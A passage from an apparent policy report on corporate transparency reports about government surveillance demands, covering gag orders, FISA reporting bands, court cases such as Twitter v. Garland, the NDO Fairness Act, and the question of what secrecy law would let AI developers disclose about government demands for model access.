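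A count of distinct phone numbers is a better measure of reach, but the NSA had no technical means of producing one until that May. Between 23 May and the end of the year, it received records involving 19,372,544 phone numbers. The law barred the records from including names, locations or the content of calls. Readers therefore could not tell from the number of orders how many people the programme affected, and would overestimate it from the number of records. The number of records also does not show how little information each one contained.

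Just Security's *The Intel Community's Annual Transparency Report Raises More Questions Than It Answers* noted the increase in records in 2017 and suggested that the reform might not be working as well as Congress had intended. PCLOB, the federal board that reviews counterterrorism programmes for their effect on privacy, later drew the same contrast between few orders and many records. Both could do so only because ODNI had published both numbers. Telephone companies' reports had no equivalent figure for records.

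The bulk programme had been even less visible in company reports. In its first report, published in February 2014, AT&T said that FISA orders for non-content data had affected between 0 and 999 customers. ACLU of Northern California's *AT&T’s First Transparency Report Reveals Warrantless Demands for Customer Data* called this misleading, because the government was using the same law to justify collecting phone records in bulk, possibly including those of millions of AT&T customers.

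AT&T may nevertheless have followed the rules exactly. According to an explanation quoted by Techdirt (2014), the rules let a company report how many phone numbers the orders "targeted", and an order for everyone's records targets no particular number. *AT&T*, a post on the national security blog emptywheel, estimated that Verizon would have had to report four orders affecting 107.7 million customers to give a complete account.

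### Yahoo's search of everyone's incoming mail

In 2015 Yahoo secretly built software to search all its customers' incoming email for a set of characters supplied by US intelligence officials. The public found out in October 2016 from a Reuters story, which was based on two former employees and a third person and ran in Fortune as *Yahoo Has Reportedly Been Spying on Hundreds of Millions of Its Mail* (2016). Yahoo's executives had not told the company's security team, which found the program within weeks and at first suspected hackers. Some surveillance experts said it was the first known case of an American internet company agreeing to search every arriving message for a spy agency.

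Yahoo called the story misleading and said that the scanning it described did not exist on its systems. But *The New York Times* later reported, according to a Stanford Law School summary, that the Justice Department had obtained a single order from a surveillance court judge, and that Yahoo had complied using a system for detecting spam and child sexual abuse images. The order concerned a digital "signature" that officials associated with a state-sponsored terrorist organisation. *Yahoo Email Scanning For U.S. Spy Agency Shows Push to Recast Privacy* (2016), a second Reuters story, published by Fortune, described the target as one person or a small team working for a foreign government.

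Yahoo had already published its report for the first half of 2015, when the security team found the software. SecurityWeek's *U.S. Gov Makes 5,221 Requests for Yahoo! User Data in First Half* lists 5,221 U.S. government requests covering 8,424 accounts. Yahoo also reported that FISA demands had sought content from 21,000 to 21,499 accounts, according to TechCrunch's *Yahoo scanned users’ email for U.S. intelligence agencies* (2016). Nobody could have guessed from these numbers that the company had searched the mail of hundreds of millions of people. TechCrunch could not tell whether Reuters had overstated the search or Yahoo had deliberately left it out of the report.

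Yahoo could also have counted the order correctly without revealing anything. One order would have raised its number of FISA demands by one, which makes no visible difference when a company publishes the number as a range of 500. The reported number of accounts might not have changed. Yahoo's *United States* report for the second half of 2024 uses the unit "Govt. Specified Accounts". The 2015 order specified a signature, apparently because officials did not know which accounts their target was using. If Yahoo used the same unit in 2015, it would not have counted the accounts it searched.

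The court had barred Yahoo from revealing the order. Even if Yahoo had been allowed to publish exact figures, readers would have seen only one more order. They would also have needed a written explanation that the government had required Yahoo to search everyone's mail. Official statistics would not have provided this either, since Reuters expected ODNI's planned estimate of how many Americans were caught up in surveillance to leave out such orders.

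Yahoo itself came to want more disclosure. Later that October, it wrote to James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, about the Reuters story. Fortune (2016) quotes the company as saying it hoped to set "a stronger precedent of transparency" for its users and other citizens.

### Companies that stopped reporting

Two technology companies published transparency reports in 2012 and 71 did in 2020, according to figures Ballard and Parsons cite from the digital rights group Access Now. *Center Co-Chaired Project Sheds Light on Government Data Requests to Companies* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2015) reports that the number was already around 60 by November 2015.

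By 2019, Nextgov could find no well-known technology company that had begun publishing reports since early 2016, and several had stopped. The cable company Charter bought Time Warner Cable in 2016, ended its reports for some 15 million customers and removed the old ones from its website. Verizon, which published reports, transferred about 2.2 million broadband accounts to Frontier, which did not. EBay appeared to have stopped after 2013. The Internet Archive, a non-profit library that supports the practice, had published no report since the one for 2015 because it lacked the time to compile the numbers.

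Access Now has kept an index of the reports since 2014, and its update *Going dark* confirmed the slowdown. It found that only 12 of the 70 companies in the index had published a report for every year since their first. But it also puts the share of companies that failed to report continuously at 15.71%, which would be 11 of the 70. Most companies missed at least a year according to the first figure, but few did according to the second, so the overall rate is uncertain. Individual cases are clearer; Medium and DreamHost, for example, each published one report in five years.

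More recently, companies outside North America and Europe have also begun publishing reports, including MTN in Africa, MercadoLibre in Latin America and Kakao in South Korea. Access Now's *Ten years of tracking transparency* (2025) welcomes this, but also describes the most serious reversal so far. In September 2024 X, formerly Twitter, published its first report in some time and removed all its earlier ones, which went back to 2011.

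Ranking Digital Rights' *P11a. Data about government demands for user information* now gives X zero out of 100, compared with 80 for Apple and Meta, 75 for Alphabet, 68 for Microsoft and 35 for Amazon. X's score may be somewhat harsh, because its new report came out after the assessment's cutoff (Global Voices, *A decade of digital rights*, 2025).

X's decision did particular damage because the reports are most informative as a series. Bellon and colleagues make this point about the government's mistaken total for 2021. On its own, 39,214 looks plausible, but a reader who knew the previous year's total was 24,225 would have had reason to question it. When a company deletes ten years of reports, outsiders can't make that kind of comparison unless somebody has kept copies.

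Specialists who collected the figures year after year learned the most from surveillance reports. They could find out roughly how often agencies used ordinary legal process, which companies received the most demands and how often those companies handed over data. Other people mostly learned these things second-hand, if at all. The reports were a poor guide to how many people a demand affected, and they gave no warning of new kinds of surveillance, which the public learned about from leaks. Many demands for model access are the first of their kind. These cases matter most, and a bare count would be least informative about them.

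## What gag orders and reporting bands kept out of the reports

Readers of company reports got no warning of new kinds of surveillance, partly because of how companies counted demands and partly because the law stopped companies from revealing more. For example, a gag order barred Yahoo from disclosing its search of all its users' mail.

US law forbids companies from revealing individual national security demands and limits how precisely they can report the total. In ordinary criminal cases, companies can publish exact totals, but a judge can forbid them from telling anyone, including the customer, about a particular demand.

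### The gag on national security demands

The FBI can attach a gag order to a national security letter (NSL) without asking a judge if a senior official certifies that disclosure may endanger national security or someone's life, or interfere with an investigation or diplomatic relations. The company then may not reveal that the FBI asked for the records, though it can ask a court to review the gag order. Companies that receive FISA orders generally have to keep them secret too, and can challenge that requirement in the special court that oversees such surveillance. *Twitter, Inc. v. Garland* (Bress and VanDyke, 2023), a federal appeals court ruling, sets out these rules.

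Until 2014 the government also treated the totals as classified. Early that year James Clapper, then director of national intelligence, declassified some figures. On the same day the Justice Department wrote to Facebook, Google, LinkedIn, Microsoft and Yahoo to explain what they could publish.

Under this settlement, Google gave its figures in reporting bands 1,000 wide, such as 0–999, instead of exact numbers. The USA FREEDOM Act halved the width to 500 the following year, and Google (2015) applied the narrower bands to all its figures back to 2009.

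### Four ways to publish a number

The 2015 Act gives a company under a gag order four reporting options, now in section 1874 of title 50 of the US Code. The table below follows the text of the law on FindLaw. The same bands still applied in April 2026, according to PolicyRisk's *Public Reporting by Persons Subject to Orders*.

| Option | Frequency | What the company counts | Narrowest range | Delay |
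|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Twice a year | NSLs, FISA demands for content and FISA demands for other data, each separately, with some detail on the legal powers used | 0–999 | None for NSLs, 180 days for FISA |
| 2 | Twice a year | The same three categories, without the extra detail | 0–499 | None for NSLs, 180 days for FISA |
| 3 | Twice a year | All national security demands together | 0–249 | None |
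| 4 | Once a year | All national security demands together | 0–99 | One year |

Under each option, the company can also give a range for the number of "customer selectors" that the demands targeted. A selector is an identifier such as an email address or a telephone number.

Companies have to choose between narrower bands and a more detailed breakdown of the demands. Option 2 separates the FBI's letters from orders for the content of messages, but its bands are five times as wide as those of option 4. Option 4 has the narrowest bands, but it combines every kind of demand, and its figures are at least a year old. OpenAI's range of 0–249 matches option 3, and Anthropic's annual range of 0–99 matches option 4.

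The first two options have a further delay for new services. If a company receives its first FISA order for a new platform or product, it must leave that order out of its figures for 540 days. A company that received such an order on 1 March 2026 could not include it until late August 2027. The delay doesn't apply to improved versions of a product that is already public, so it covers a new AI product only if that product counts as a new service rather than an upgrade.

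The options also cover only demands with which the company "was required to comply", so a letter that a company defeated in court might never appear in the figures, though readers might find it especially interesting.

Officials can allow more disclosure without a new law, because the statute lets the government and a company agree to publish the information at another time or in another form. But the government doesn't have to consider a company's request for such an agreement or explain a refusal.

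### What a band hides

Under option 4, a company that received 3 demands in a year and a company that received 90 would both report 0–99. If the first company's demands rose thirtyfold to 90 the next year, its report would look the same. But if a company went from 99 demands to 100, its report would change from 0–99 to 100–199, and a careless reader might think the number had doubled.

Adding companies' reports together increases the uncertainty. If ten companies each report receiving 0–99 national security demands, the total could be anywhere from 0 to 990. A journalist with all ten reports could not tell whether such demands on the industry were rare or routine.

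The bands are less of a problem for the largest companies. Google's public list of corrections to its reports gives the number of accounts affected by FISA requests as 7,000–7,499 in the first half of 2011 and 19,000–19,499 in the first half of 2015. A band of 500 is less than 3% of the later number, so readers could see that the number of affected accounts had more than doubled.

Google also published the number of requests as a band, which was 500–999 in every half-year over the same period. The actual number could have nearly doubled or halved without changing the published band.

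Google's mistakes sometimes hid more than the reporting bands did. In September 2017, it corrected the reported number of accounts for the first half of 2013 from 9,500–9,999 to 14,000–14,499. The original range was 4,500 accounts too low, nine times the width of the band.

Because the lowest band starts at zero, a company that has received few or no national security demands can't reveal whether it has received any. Google got past this limit once. In October 2016, after the FBI lifted the gag on one NSL from the second half of 2015, Google changed its range for that period from 0–499 to 1–499, which showed that it had received at least one letter.

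The FBI lifted that gag because of another part of the 2015 Act. NSL gags could previously last forever, but the Justice Department must now review them regularly and end those it no longer needs. Google then published the letters themselves, with some details removed for privacy. *Sharing National Security Letters with the public* (Salgado, 2016) lists eleven. Readers can learn much more about what the FBI asks for from these letters than from a band. But they can see only the letters whose gags have ended, so they can't tell how typical these are.

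### Twitter's attempt to publish exact numbers

Twitter wanted to give more detail than the 2014 settlement allowed. On 1 April 2014 it sent the FBI a two-page draft report on the demands it received in the second half of 2013. The draft gave exact numbers, including zero where accurate. It also used narrower ranges that began at one, such as 1–24 for all demands combined, and compared Twitter's figures with those of the five companies in the settlement.

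The FBI replied in September that these details were classified. It would let Twitter tell users that the demands had affected "only an infinitesimally small percentage" of them, but wouldn't let it publish the percentage, which users needed to judge that claim for themselves.

Twitter sued in October 2014, arguing that the ban violated its right to free speech. Jay Tabb, who ran the FBI's national security branch, gave the most detailed public account of the government's reasons. He argued that exact figures would reveal when the government's interest in a platform was rising or falling, whether it was collecting the content of messages, and whether it had used a particular legal power there. Terrorists and foreign spies could then work out which services were safe, he said. He also argued that if Twitter won, other companies would publish the same details, which together would give adversaries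 "a comprehensive picture" of American surveillance.

This is a version of the mosaic argument, and it is strongest when a company has received no demands. If a small messaging service could announce that twice a year, spies as well as customers would learn that nobody seemed to be watching it. The argument is weaker for a service as large as Google, which everyone assumes receives many demands. It also applies only to figures for individual companies. The government publishes exact national totals, such as the 14 orders for call records in 2018, but these don't help anyone choose a safe service.

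#### Evidence that Twitter's lawyers could not see

The trial judge at first found the government's evidence too thin. She also told officials to go ahead with security clearances for two of Twitter's lawyers. The lead lawyer, Lee Rubin, passed the background check, but the FBI still refused to show him the classified evidence because he had no "need to know" it. The government then gave the judge a more detailed secret statement, and after reading it she ruled against Twitter.

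The Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, agreed with her in March 2023. It applied strict scrutiny, the most demanding test in American free-speech law, which requires the government to show that a restriction is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. The judges accepted that Twitter had a real interest in speaking about surveillance but upheld the ban, explaining that their reasoning depended "principally" on classified material they couldn't describe. Judge VanDyke agreed with the result but thought the public evidence was enough.

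The judges also had to decide whether the government should have gone to court itself. In a 1965 case about film censorship, *Freedman v. Maryland*, the Supreme Court held that a censor must quickly seek a judge's approval and prove that the ban is justified. The Ninth Circuit decided that this rule did not apply, because the ban on Twitter covered only information the company had received from the government through a confidential process. It relied partly on a 1990 Supreme Court case about a grand jury, which hears evidence in secret and decides whether to bring criminal charges. The justices let a witness reveal his own testimony after the grand jury had finished, but left in place a ban on revealing other witnesses' testimony.

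It is debatable whether a total belongs on the government's side of that line, because the FBI writes each letter but the company compiles the total. The trial judge had said that requiring approval before a company publishes such figures "closely resembles" the old censorship systems. In 2008 another appeals court had required the *Freedman* protections for gags on national security letters, under the law as it stood before 2015.

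Twitter, by then renamed X, asked the Supreme Court to decide whether the *Freedman* protections should apply and whether courts should use an even stricter test, according to SCOTUSblog's *X Corp. v. Garland*. On 8 January 2024, the justices declined to hear the case. Raymond (2024), in *US Supreme Court rejects X Corp's surveillance disclosure challenge*, quotes Elon Musk, X's owner, as calling this "disappointing".

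EFF, which supported Twitter in the case, called the Ninth Circuit's decision "a new low in judicial deference" to claims of national security. That is a little harsh, because the judges examined the secret evidence rather than accept the FBI's word. But outsiders can't tell whether the evidence justified the ban, and Twitter's lawyers had to argue without seeing it.

The courts took almost ten years to decide whether Twitter could publish its numbers for six months of 2013. The government must also declassify information after ten years by default, although officials can extend that to 25. Even if Twitter had won, the figures would have come too late for anyone who wanted to know how much surveillance there was at the time.

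### Gag orders in criminal cases

Gag orders in criminal cases come from the Stored Communications Act of 1986. Under section 2705(b) of title 18, a judge must bar a company from revealing a subpoena, warrant or court order if there is reason to believe that disclosure will endanger someone's safety, lead to flight from prosecution, destruction of evidence or intimidation of witnesses, or otherwise seriously harm an investigation or delay a trial. The law sets no maximum length for the order.

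A company under a gag order can still include the secret demand in its totals. Meta, for example, reports the number of American requests it receives and the share that come with a gag order. The order hides the details of the case from the public and stops the customer from objecting before the company hands over the data.

Jason Foster, a Senate lawyer who ran investigations into the Justice Department, did not learn for six years that the department had sought his records. In September 2017, a grand jury subpoena ordered Google to hand over data about his email account and telephone numbers. The accompanying gag order was for one year, and the government had it extended each year from 2018 to 2021. Google could not tell him until October 2023 (Rogers, 2026, *In re: Application of the United States*). No one could have learned from Google's published count for 2017 that the department was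 seeking the records of people who investigated it.

#### Microsoft's lawsuit

In April 2016 Microsoft sued the Justice Department over these orders, using its own records as evidence. It had received 5,624 federal demands for customer data in 18 months, and 2,576 of them (46%) came with a gag order, according to CIO's *Microsoft: Government's data gag order practices worse than first thought*. Of those gag orders, 1,752 (68%) had no end date, according to Microsoft's *Keeping secrecy the exception, not the rule* (2016).

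Microsoft argued that gag orders had become routine, though it didn't dispute that secrecy is sometimes necessary, for instance when a suspect might destroy evidence or hurt someone. The number of gag orders without an end date supports this argument, since few investigations can need secrecy forever. Microsoft could show the problem only because it had recorded how many demands were secret and for how long, as well as the total of 5,624.

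In October 2017, the Justice Department issued a new policy for federal prosecutors (Rosenstein 2017, *Policy Regarding Applications for Protective Orders Pursuant to 18 U.S.C. § 2705(b)*). Prosecutors had to explain why each gag order was necessary and could ask for more than a year only in "exceptional circumstances", according to Crowell & Moring's *Gag Orders on Tech Companies*. Microsoft then dropped its case, and its president, Brad Smith, called the policy an "important step", according to ITPro's *Microsoft drops suit as US authorities limit data gag orders*.

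This is a better example of influence than most in the history of surveillance reports, because a government agency changed its own rules after a company disclosed figures. But the lawsuit probably had more effect than the publicity, since no court had ruled on whether the orders were lawful and the department had reason to avoid a ruling.

The policy also did not change the law, so the department could revise the policy again. Representative Jamie Raskin told the House in August 2026 that the limit was now three years, and that officials could "rescind, suspend, or even just ignore it at will". If he is right about the limit, the department has loosened the rule that led Microsoft to drop its case.

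#### A gag order without a subpoena

Prosecutors have also tried to obtain gag orders in bulk. In December 2023 the US Attorney in Washington asked a magistrate judge for a gag order that prosecutors could attach to any subpoena for user records they issued over the next year in one investigation, whatever the company or account. The judge agreed the same day. She required prosecutors to decide, each time they used the order, that disclosure would cause one of the harms listed in the law.

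A few weeks later, the government served X with a subpoena for records about two users and attached this order. X objected, and in July 2025 the federal appeals court in Washington ruled in its favour. Garcia (2025) explains in *In re: Sealed Case* that the law requires a judge to find reason to believe that disclosure will cause harm, and that the magistrate had "outsourced" this decision to the government. The magistrate had justified a year of secrecy in two sentences. But a suspect might be arrested or die during that year, or the investigation might become public, and the gag would then have no purpose.

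The ruling is narrow. The court doubted that any order this broad could be lawful, but it did not ban all advance orders or decide whether this one violated the First Amendment. Paul, Weiss' *DC Circuit Limits Scope of Non-Disclosure Orders Under the Stored Communications Act* notes that the ruling's wider effect may depend on later cases. The government had told the court it was likely to seek similar orders again.

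In February 2026 the same court made it harder for outsiders to check how prosecutors obtain gag orders. Empower Oversight, a group that Foster founded, had asked to see the government's applications for the orders that kept his subpoena secret. The court ruled that most of the applications' contents must stay sealed because they related to a grand jury, so the public can read only standard passages about jurisdiction and the law. The investigation had ended and the gag had expired, but the judges noted that secrecy also protects people a grand jury investigates but never charges. The court let the trial judge consider whether a later inspector general's report justified reopening the question.

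*DC Circ. Gag Order Rulings Reveal A Digital Privacy Paradox* (Rosen and Sujeeth, 2026) argues that the two decisions contradict each other. Judges must now examine requests for secrecy more carefully, but the public may never learn whether they did. The company that receives the order is often the only outsider able to challenge it, and must do so without seeing all the evidence. The trial judge in X's case had relied on material that X mostly could not read.

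There is some evidence that judges have approved gags without knowing important facts. Microsoft's *House passes historic reforms to rein in secret surveillance* describes leak investigations under the first Trump administration in which prosecutors obtained gags with standard wording and did not tell the court that some of the accounts belonged to members of Congress. They renewed the gags for years, in some cases after the investigation had become public. Under President Biden, prosecutors investigating efforts to overturn the 2020 election sought lawmakers' telephone records and again did not tell the judge whose numbers they were.

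Secrecy may still have been justified in the second investigation. Raskin defended those gags because Trump had a habit of pressuring witnesses. X separately challenged a gag on a search warrant for Trump's Twitter account, and a lower court upheld it because telling Trump would have jeopardised the investigation. The Supreme Court refused to hear X's appeal, according to Silicon UK's *US Supreme Court Rejects X's Trump Appeal*.

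#### The NDO Fairness Act

The House of Representatives passed a bill to limit these gags on 31 August 2026, by a voice vote. The Congressional Record's *NDO Fairness Act of 2025* (2026) contains the text and the debate. The bill would change the rules in several ways:

- A gag could last at most 90 days, or a year in cases of child sexual exploitation, and each extension would need a new decision by a judge.
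- The judge would have to read the individual demand and, in most cases, give written reasons based on specific facts. No less restrictive alternative could be available.
- Prosecutors would have to tell the judge whether the customer was a suspect and already knew about the investigation.
- When the gag ended, the government would have to notify the customer within five business days and, if asked, supply a copy of the data it had obtained.
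- The Justice Department would publish yearly figures for each federal district, including how many gags prosecutors requested, how many judges granted or refused, and how many affected the news media.

The yearly figures would provide information that company reports can't, because each company knows only about its own gag orders and none knows how often judges refuse one. If judges approved almost every application, critics would have better evidence that the process was a formality.

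Both parties supported the bill in the debate, though for different reasons. Its Republican sponsor, Scott Fitzgerald, presented the gags on lawmakers' telephone records as an abuse. Raskin, a Democrat, thought those gags were lawful and the law itself was too weak. Microsoft also supports the bill, but accepts temporary secrecy in cases such as terrorism, child exploitation and cyber attacks by foreign states.

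The Senate received the bill on 14 September and sent it to its Judiciary Committee, and FastDemocracy's *NDO Fairness Act of 2025* records no later step. A Senate version, U.S. Congress' *NDO Fairness Act of 2026* (2026), dates from January. The bill's prospects are uncertain because the House had passed it twice before without it becoming law. The bill would leave the rules for NSLs and FISA orders unchanged, so companies would still have to report those demands in bands.

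### Demands for push-notification records

The gags described so far hid individual cases or made a number less precise, but the public knew that subpoenas, NSLs and FISA orders existed. In December 2023, Senator Ron Wyden revealed a kind of demand that the public had not known about. He wrote to the attorney general that governments were asking Apple and Google for records of push notifications, the alerts that apps send to a phone.

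Most of these alerts pass through Apple's or Google's servers, so the companies can hold records of which app sent an alert, when, and to which account. An investigator who knows only that a suspect uses a certain messaging app may be able to identify the suspect from these records, even if the app encrypts its messages.

Wyden's office had received a tip in 2022 that foreign governments were demanding these records. When his staff asked Apple and Google about it, the companies replied that the US government restricted what they could reveal. Wyden asked the Justice Department to let the companies tell the public about the practice and publish totals. He accepted that a court might temporarily stop them from notifying a particular customer.

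Apple then confirmed that the federal government had prohibited it from sharing any information, and said it would add these requests to its transparency report now that the method was public. Within days it began requiring a judge's order before handing over the records, as Google already did. It later introduced a separate category for requests based on push tokens, the codes that direct an alert to a phone.

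Apple's earlier totals may have included some of these demands under other headings, but readers could not have identified them. A senator revealed the practice after staff followed up on a tip, and Apple added the demands to its report afterwards. The government presumably wanted secrecy because suspects would turn off their notifications if they knew about the method. That concern is reasonable, but it could justify hiding any technique for as long as it works, and the public could not debate whether police should need a warrant to use this one.

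This is a close precedent for demands for model access, which also have no line in the developers' reports.

### Britain's secret notice to Apple

Britain's Investigatory Powers Act 2016 lets the home secretary give a company a technical capability notice, which requires it to maintain the ability to comply with surveillance warrants. The company may not reveal the notice's existence or contents without the home secretary's permission. These notices have no equivalent of the American reporting bands, and a count would reveal little anyway, because one notice can affect every customer a company has.

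In February 2025 *The Washington Post* reported that Apple had received such a notice the previous month. It concerned Advanced Data Protection, an optional setting that encrypts a customer's cloud backups so that Apple can't read them. According to the newspaper, the government wanted to be able to read any user's encrypted backups, anywhere in the world. The Home Office would neither confirm nor deny that the notice existed.

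Two weeks later Apple stopped offering the setting to new users in Britain. It expressed disappointment but did not mention a notice, and could not legally have done so. British customers could see that they had lost a security feature but had to rely on the press to learn why.

Apple also challenged the government at the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints about surveillance in Britain. The Home Office asked the tribunal to keep the existence of the case secret, arguing that disclosure would harm national security. In April 2025 the judges refused, because they did not accept that revealing "the bare details of the case", such as who was suing whom, would cause that harm. They declined to say whether the press reports about the notice were accurate.

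The tribunal was more willing than the Ninth Circuit to reject a claim that secrecy was necessary, but it had much less to decide. The parties' names had been in the newspapers for weeks, while Twitter wanted to publish numbers that only the company and the government knew.

In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, the US director of national intelligence, announced that Britain had agreed to drop its demand for access to Americans' data. In October the *Financial Times* reported that the Home Office had issued a new notice in September, this time covering only British users' backups. The Home Office again declined to confirm or deny the notice.

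## How much secrecy law would let an AI developer report

Internet companies publish ranges instead of exact numbers for the surveillance demands they receive because of surveillance law, but most demands for model access reach a developer by other routes, which have different rules. If an official calls to ask for a model with fewer refusals, the company can usually disclose the request, but an employee who discloses the same request when it is part of a classified contract may go to prison.

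The table covers the main American routes and, in the last row, British surveillance notices. On any of these routes, classified material stays secret.

| Route | May the company say it happened? | May it say how often? | May it publish the text? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informal request | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Contract with an ordinary confidentiality term | Depends on the term | Usually, if it names no customer | Only if the term or the customer allows it |
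| Unclassified defence contract with the standard disclosure clause | With written approval, or if already public | Same | Same |
| Classified contract | Usually, in general terms | Contracts usually, demands within them only after review | Only after review |
| Defense Production Act order | Yes, unless the contract restricts it | Same | Same |
| "Is informed" letter | Yes | Yes | Probably |
| Court order for technical help | Yes, unless a court seals it | Same | Same |
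| FISA directive or order | No | Only in bands that start at zero | Only if the government declassifies it |
| British notice | Only with the home secretary's permission | Same | Same |

### Informal requests

No general law stops a company from repeating what an official asked for in a meeting. OpenAI disclosed a government request when it announced that it was limiting GPT-5.6 in response. A developer could report the date of a request, the agency that made it and what the agency wanted.

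Officials may, however, need to describe secret intelligence to explain why a model worries them, and they can do that only with staff who hold security clearances and have promised not to repeat it. The voluntary reviews under the June executive order could raise the same problem. Forrest notes in *When Models Are so Capable They Can't Be Released* (2026) that officials may never publish the classified benchmarks. A developer could then say that it had submitted a model, but not which test result had brought the model into the review. The August framework is unpublished, so outsiders can't tell whether the developers promised confidentiality when they agreed to it.

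The stronger reasons for silence are commercial and political. HSF Kramer questions how voluntary the reviews are, since the government imposed export controls on Anthropic ten days after the order. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the letter partly lifting those controls credited the company's engagement with "significant progress" and recorded a commitment to work with the government on protocols and standards. A developer hoping for similar relief has little to gain from publishing officials' recent requests.

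### Contracts

#### Ordinary confidentiality

A civilian agency, or a cloud company that resells a model to one, may ask for a confidentiality clause like those in many business contracts. A developer that breaks the clause could be sued for damages and lose the customer, but would not be prosecuted. Before signing, the developer can negotiate an exception, such as a right to publish the date and general type of each demand.

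Some secrecy around government contracts exists to protect the supplier. Agencies can withhold a supplier's confidential business information when someone requests records, and federal employees commit a crime if they release trade secrets without authority. The supplier can give up this protection. The government cited corporate confidentiality for some redactions in the Pentagon contracts that The Intercept obtained, so the developers could presumably have agreed to the release of those passages.

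#### The Pentagon's disclosure clause

Defence contracts often include a stricter clause, DFARS's *Disclosure of Information* (2016). (The DFARS is the Pentagon's supplement to the federal purchasing rules.) It stops a contractor from releasing unclassified information about "any part of this contract or any program related to this contract" to anyone outside the company. It has three exceptions:

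- The contracting officer, the official who manages the contract for the government, has approved the release in writing.
- The information was already public.
- The information comes from a project that the contracting officer has determined in writing to be fundamental research, which can't involve sensitive defence information.

The contractor must ask for approval at least ten business days before the planned release and identify the information, the medium and the purpose. The clause sets no deadline for an answer and no criteria for refusing. It also requires the contractor to include a similar restriction in every subcontract, so a developer that supplies its model through a defence company would have to send its request through that company.

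Read literally, the clause covers even the number of demands made under a contract. "Anyone outside" the company would also include a senator, although a separate law protects contractors' employees who report wrongdoing to Congress. The clause doesn't bind a company still negotiating its first defence contract, so that company could report a demand it rejected before signing.

The clause may not apply to some of the best-known AI deals. The Pentagon described OpenAI's 2025 award as an "other transaction" agreement, a form of contract for prototypes that is largely exempt from the ordinary purchasing rules. Officials can choose whether to write similar restrictions into these agreements. OpenAI published parts of its February 2026 contract a day after signing it, far sooner than the ten-day procedure would normally allow, so either the contract had no such clause or officials approved the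 release quickly. A developer with enough bargaining power can evidently get permission to publish some terms.

#### Classified contracts and clearances

The rules for classified contracts are in the National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual, a federal regulation for companies that handle classified information. A contractor needs the government's approval before it publishes even unclassified information about a classified contract. But it can usually disclose without approval that it has received the contract, the subject in general terms and the total value, if none of these facts is classified. A developer could therefore report "one contract to supply models for classified networks", but not that the agency later asked for a model that refuses fewer requests. For some programmes, even the contract's existence is classified, so the company can report nothing about it.

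Employees with a clearance also each sign an agreement to protect classified information for life, and unauthorised disclosure can lead to dismissal, loss of the clearance or prosecution. This makes it hard for a company even to compile a complete report, because an engineer who works on a classified network can't describe a new demand to a transparency team member or executive who has no clearance. The six senators raised this problem in their March letters.

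### Orders under the Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act lets the president require companies to accept certain contracts for national defence and fulfil them before other work. Hegseth threatened to use it against Anthropic in February. Under the Commerce Department's rules, a priority order must be in writing and include a priority rating, a delivery date, a signature and a statement that the supplier has to comply.

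Neither the Act nor these rules contain a general ban on revealing such an order. The Act's confidentiality provision applies to officials, restricting what they may do with information they collect from companies. The criminal penalties, up to a year in prison or a $10,000 fine, are for wilfully disobeying the Act or an order under it.

But a priority order is attached to a contract, which may be classified or contain the Pentagon's disclosure clause. If Hegseth had carried out his threat, Anthropic could have announced an order with ordinary terms but might have had to withhold the details of a classified one. No developer is publicly known to have received an order under the Act to supply a model. The closest precedent is from 2023, when President Biden used the Act in a published executive order to make developers report on their most powerful models. Congress must periodically renew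 most of the Act's powers, so an order is possible only while they are in force.

### "Is informed" letters

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control office, sends these letters under a rule that does not require recipients to keep them secret.

By contrast, the confidentiality rule in the export-control statute, U.S. Code's *§ 4820. Enforcement*, requires the government to withhold licences, applications and information about enforcement from the public unless the commerce secretary decides that release is in the national interest. Congressional committees can obtain the information if their chair or most senior opposition member asks, but they generally can't publish what a company submitted in confidence.

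Companies that received government letters have spoken freely about them. Nvidia disclosed letters about its AI chips to investors in 2022 and 2025. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) described the scope of the Commerce letter and disclosed that officials had presented their evidence of a safeguard bypass only verbally. Four days later, Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reported the letter's stated concern about foreign military intelligence.

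A company could probably publish the letter itself, after removing classified information and technical details that export rules control. It would also have good reason to leave out instructions for getting around a model's safeguards.

Reports by developers would be especially useful here because the government is so restricted in what it can release. On 18 June, four members of the House asked Commerce whether it had sent equivalent letters to other frontier AI developers, and requested an answer by 26 June (*Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). If each developer reported how many such letters it had received, even when the number was zero, the members would not have needed to ask.

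### FISA directives

FISA has much stricter secrecy rules, but whether it applies to AI developers depends partly on how the law defines a provider. A Section 702 directive, which orders a company to help with surveillance of foreigners abroad, can go only to an "electronic communication service provider". U.S. Code's *§ 1881. Definitions* includes providers of "electronic communication service", which lets users send or receive communications, and of "remote computing service", which stores or processes data for the public. It takes both of these definitions from ordinary criminal-procedure law.

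In *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models*, Pfefferkorn (2026) argues that AI companies fit at least one of these categories. Courts have treated a user's exchanges with a website as electronic communications for more than 20 years, even though no human is at the other end, and she sees no reason to treat a chatbot differently. The warrant for the ChatGPT user cited the same law, which suggests that the government agrees, although she concedes that the agent may have copied the wording from a standard form. Her argument concerns criminal investigations, but it should also apply to Section 702 because FISA borrows the definitions.

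In 2024 Congress added "any other service provider" with access to equipment that is or may be used to carry or store communications. It excluded hotels, homes, community facilities and restaurants. An AI developer with its own servers seems to fit this description easily. Goitein (2026), a critic of the law, told Congress that the description covers a "dizzying range" of organisations.

Congress may have meant something much narrower. According to a statement in the Congressional Record (2024), lawmakers intended the change only for the type of technology company that had won a case in the surveillance court. That type is officially secret. *Scope of FISA Sec 702 ECSP Provision Narrowed but Remains Classified*, by Restore the Fourth, a group that campaigns against mass surveillance, reports that the scope is now narrower but still classified. *The New York Times* reported that the case involved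 a data centre. If the case did involve a data centre, the government might serve a directive on the company that houses a developer's servers, and the developer would have nothing to report because it would not know about the directive.

A company can go to the surveillance court to challenge its status as a service provider. ZwillGen, a law firm, thinks the company has a better chance if its service doesn't help users communicate, or if it falls outside the two older categories and has no technical access to messages. But winning might not protect the company from all of FISA. For surveillance of an individual target, the court can order any "specified person" to provide the necessary technical help, whether or not that person is a service provider.

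#### What has happened to Section 702

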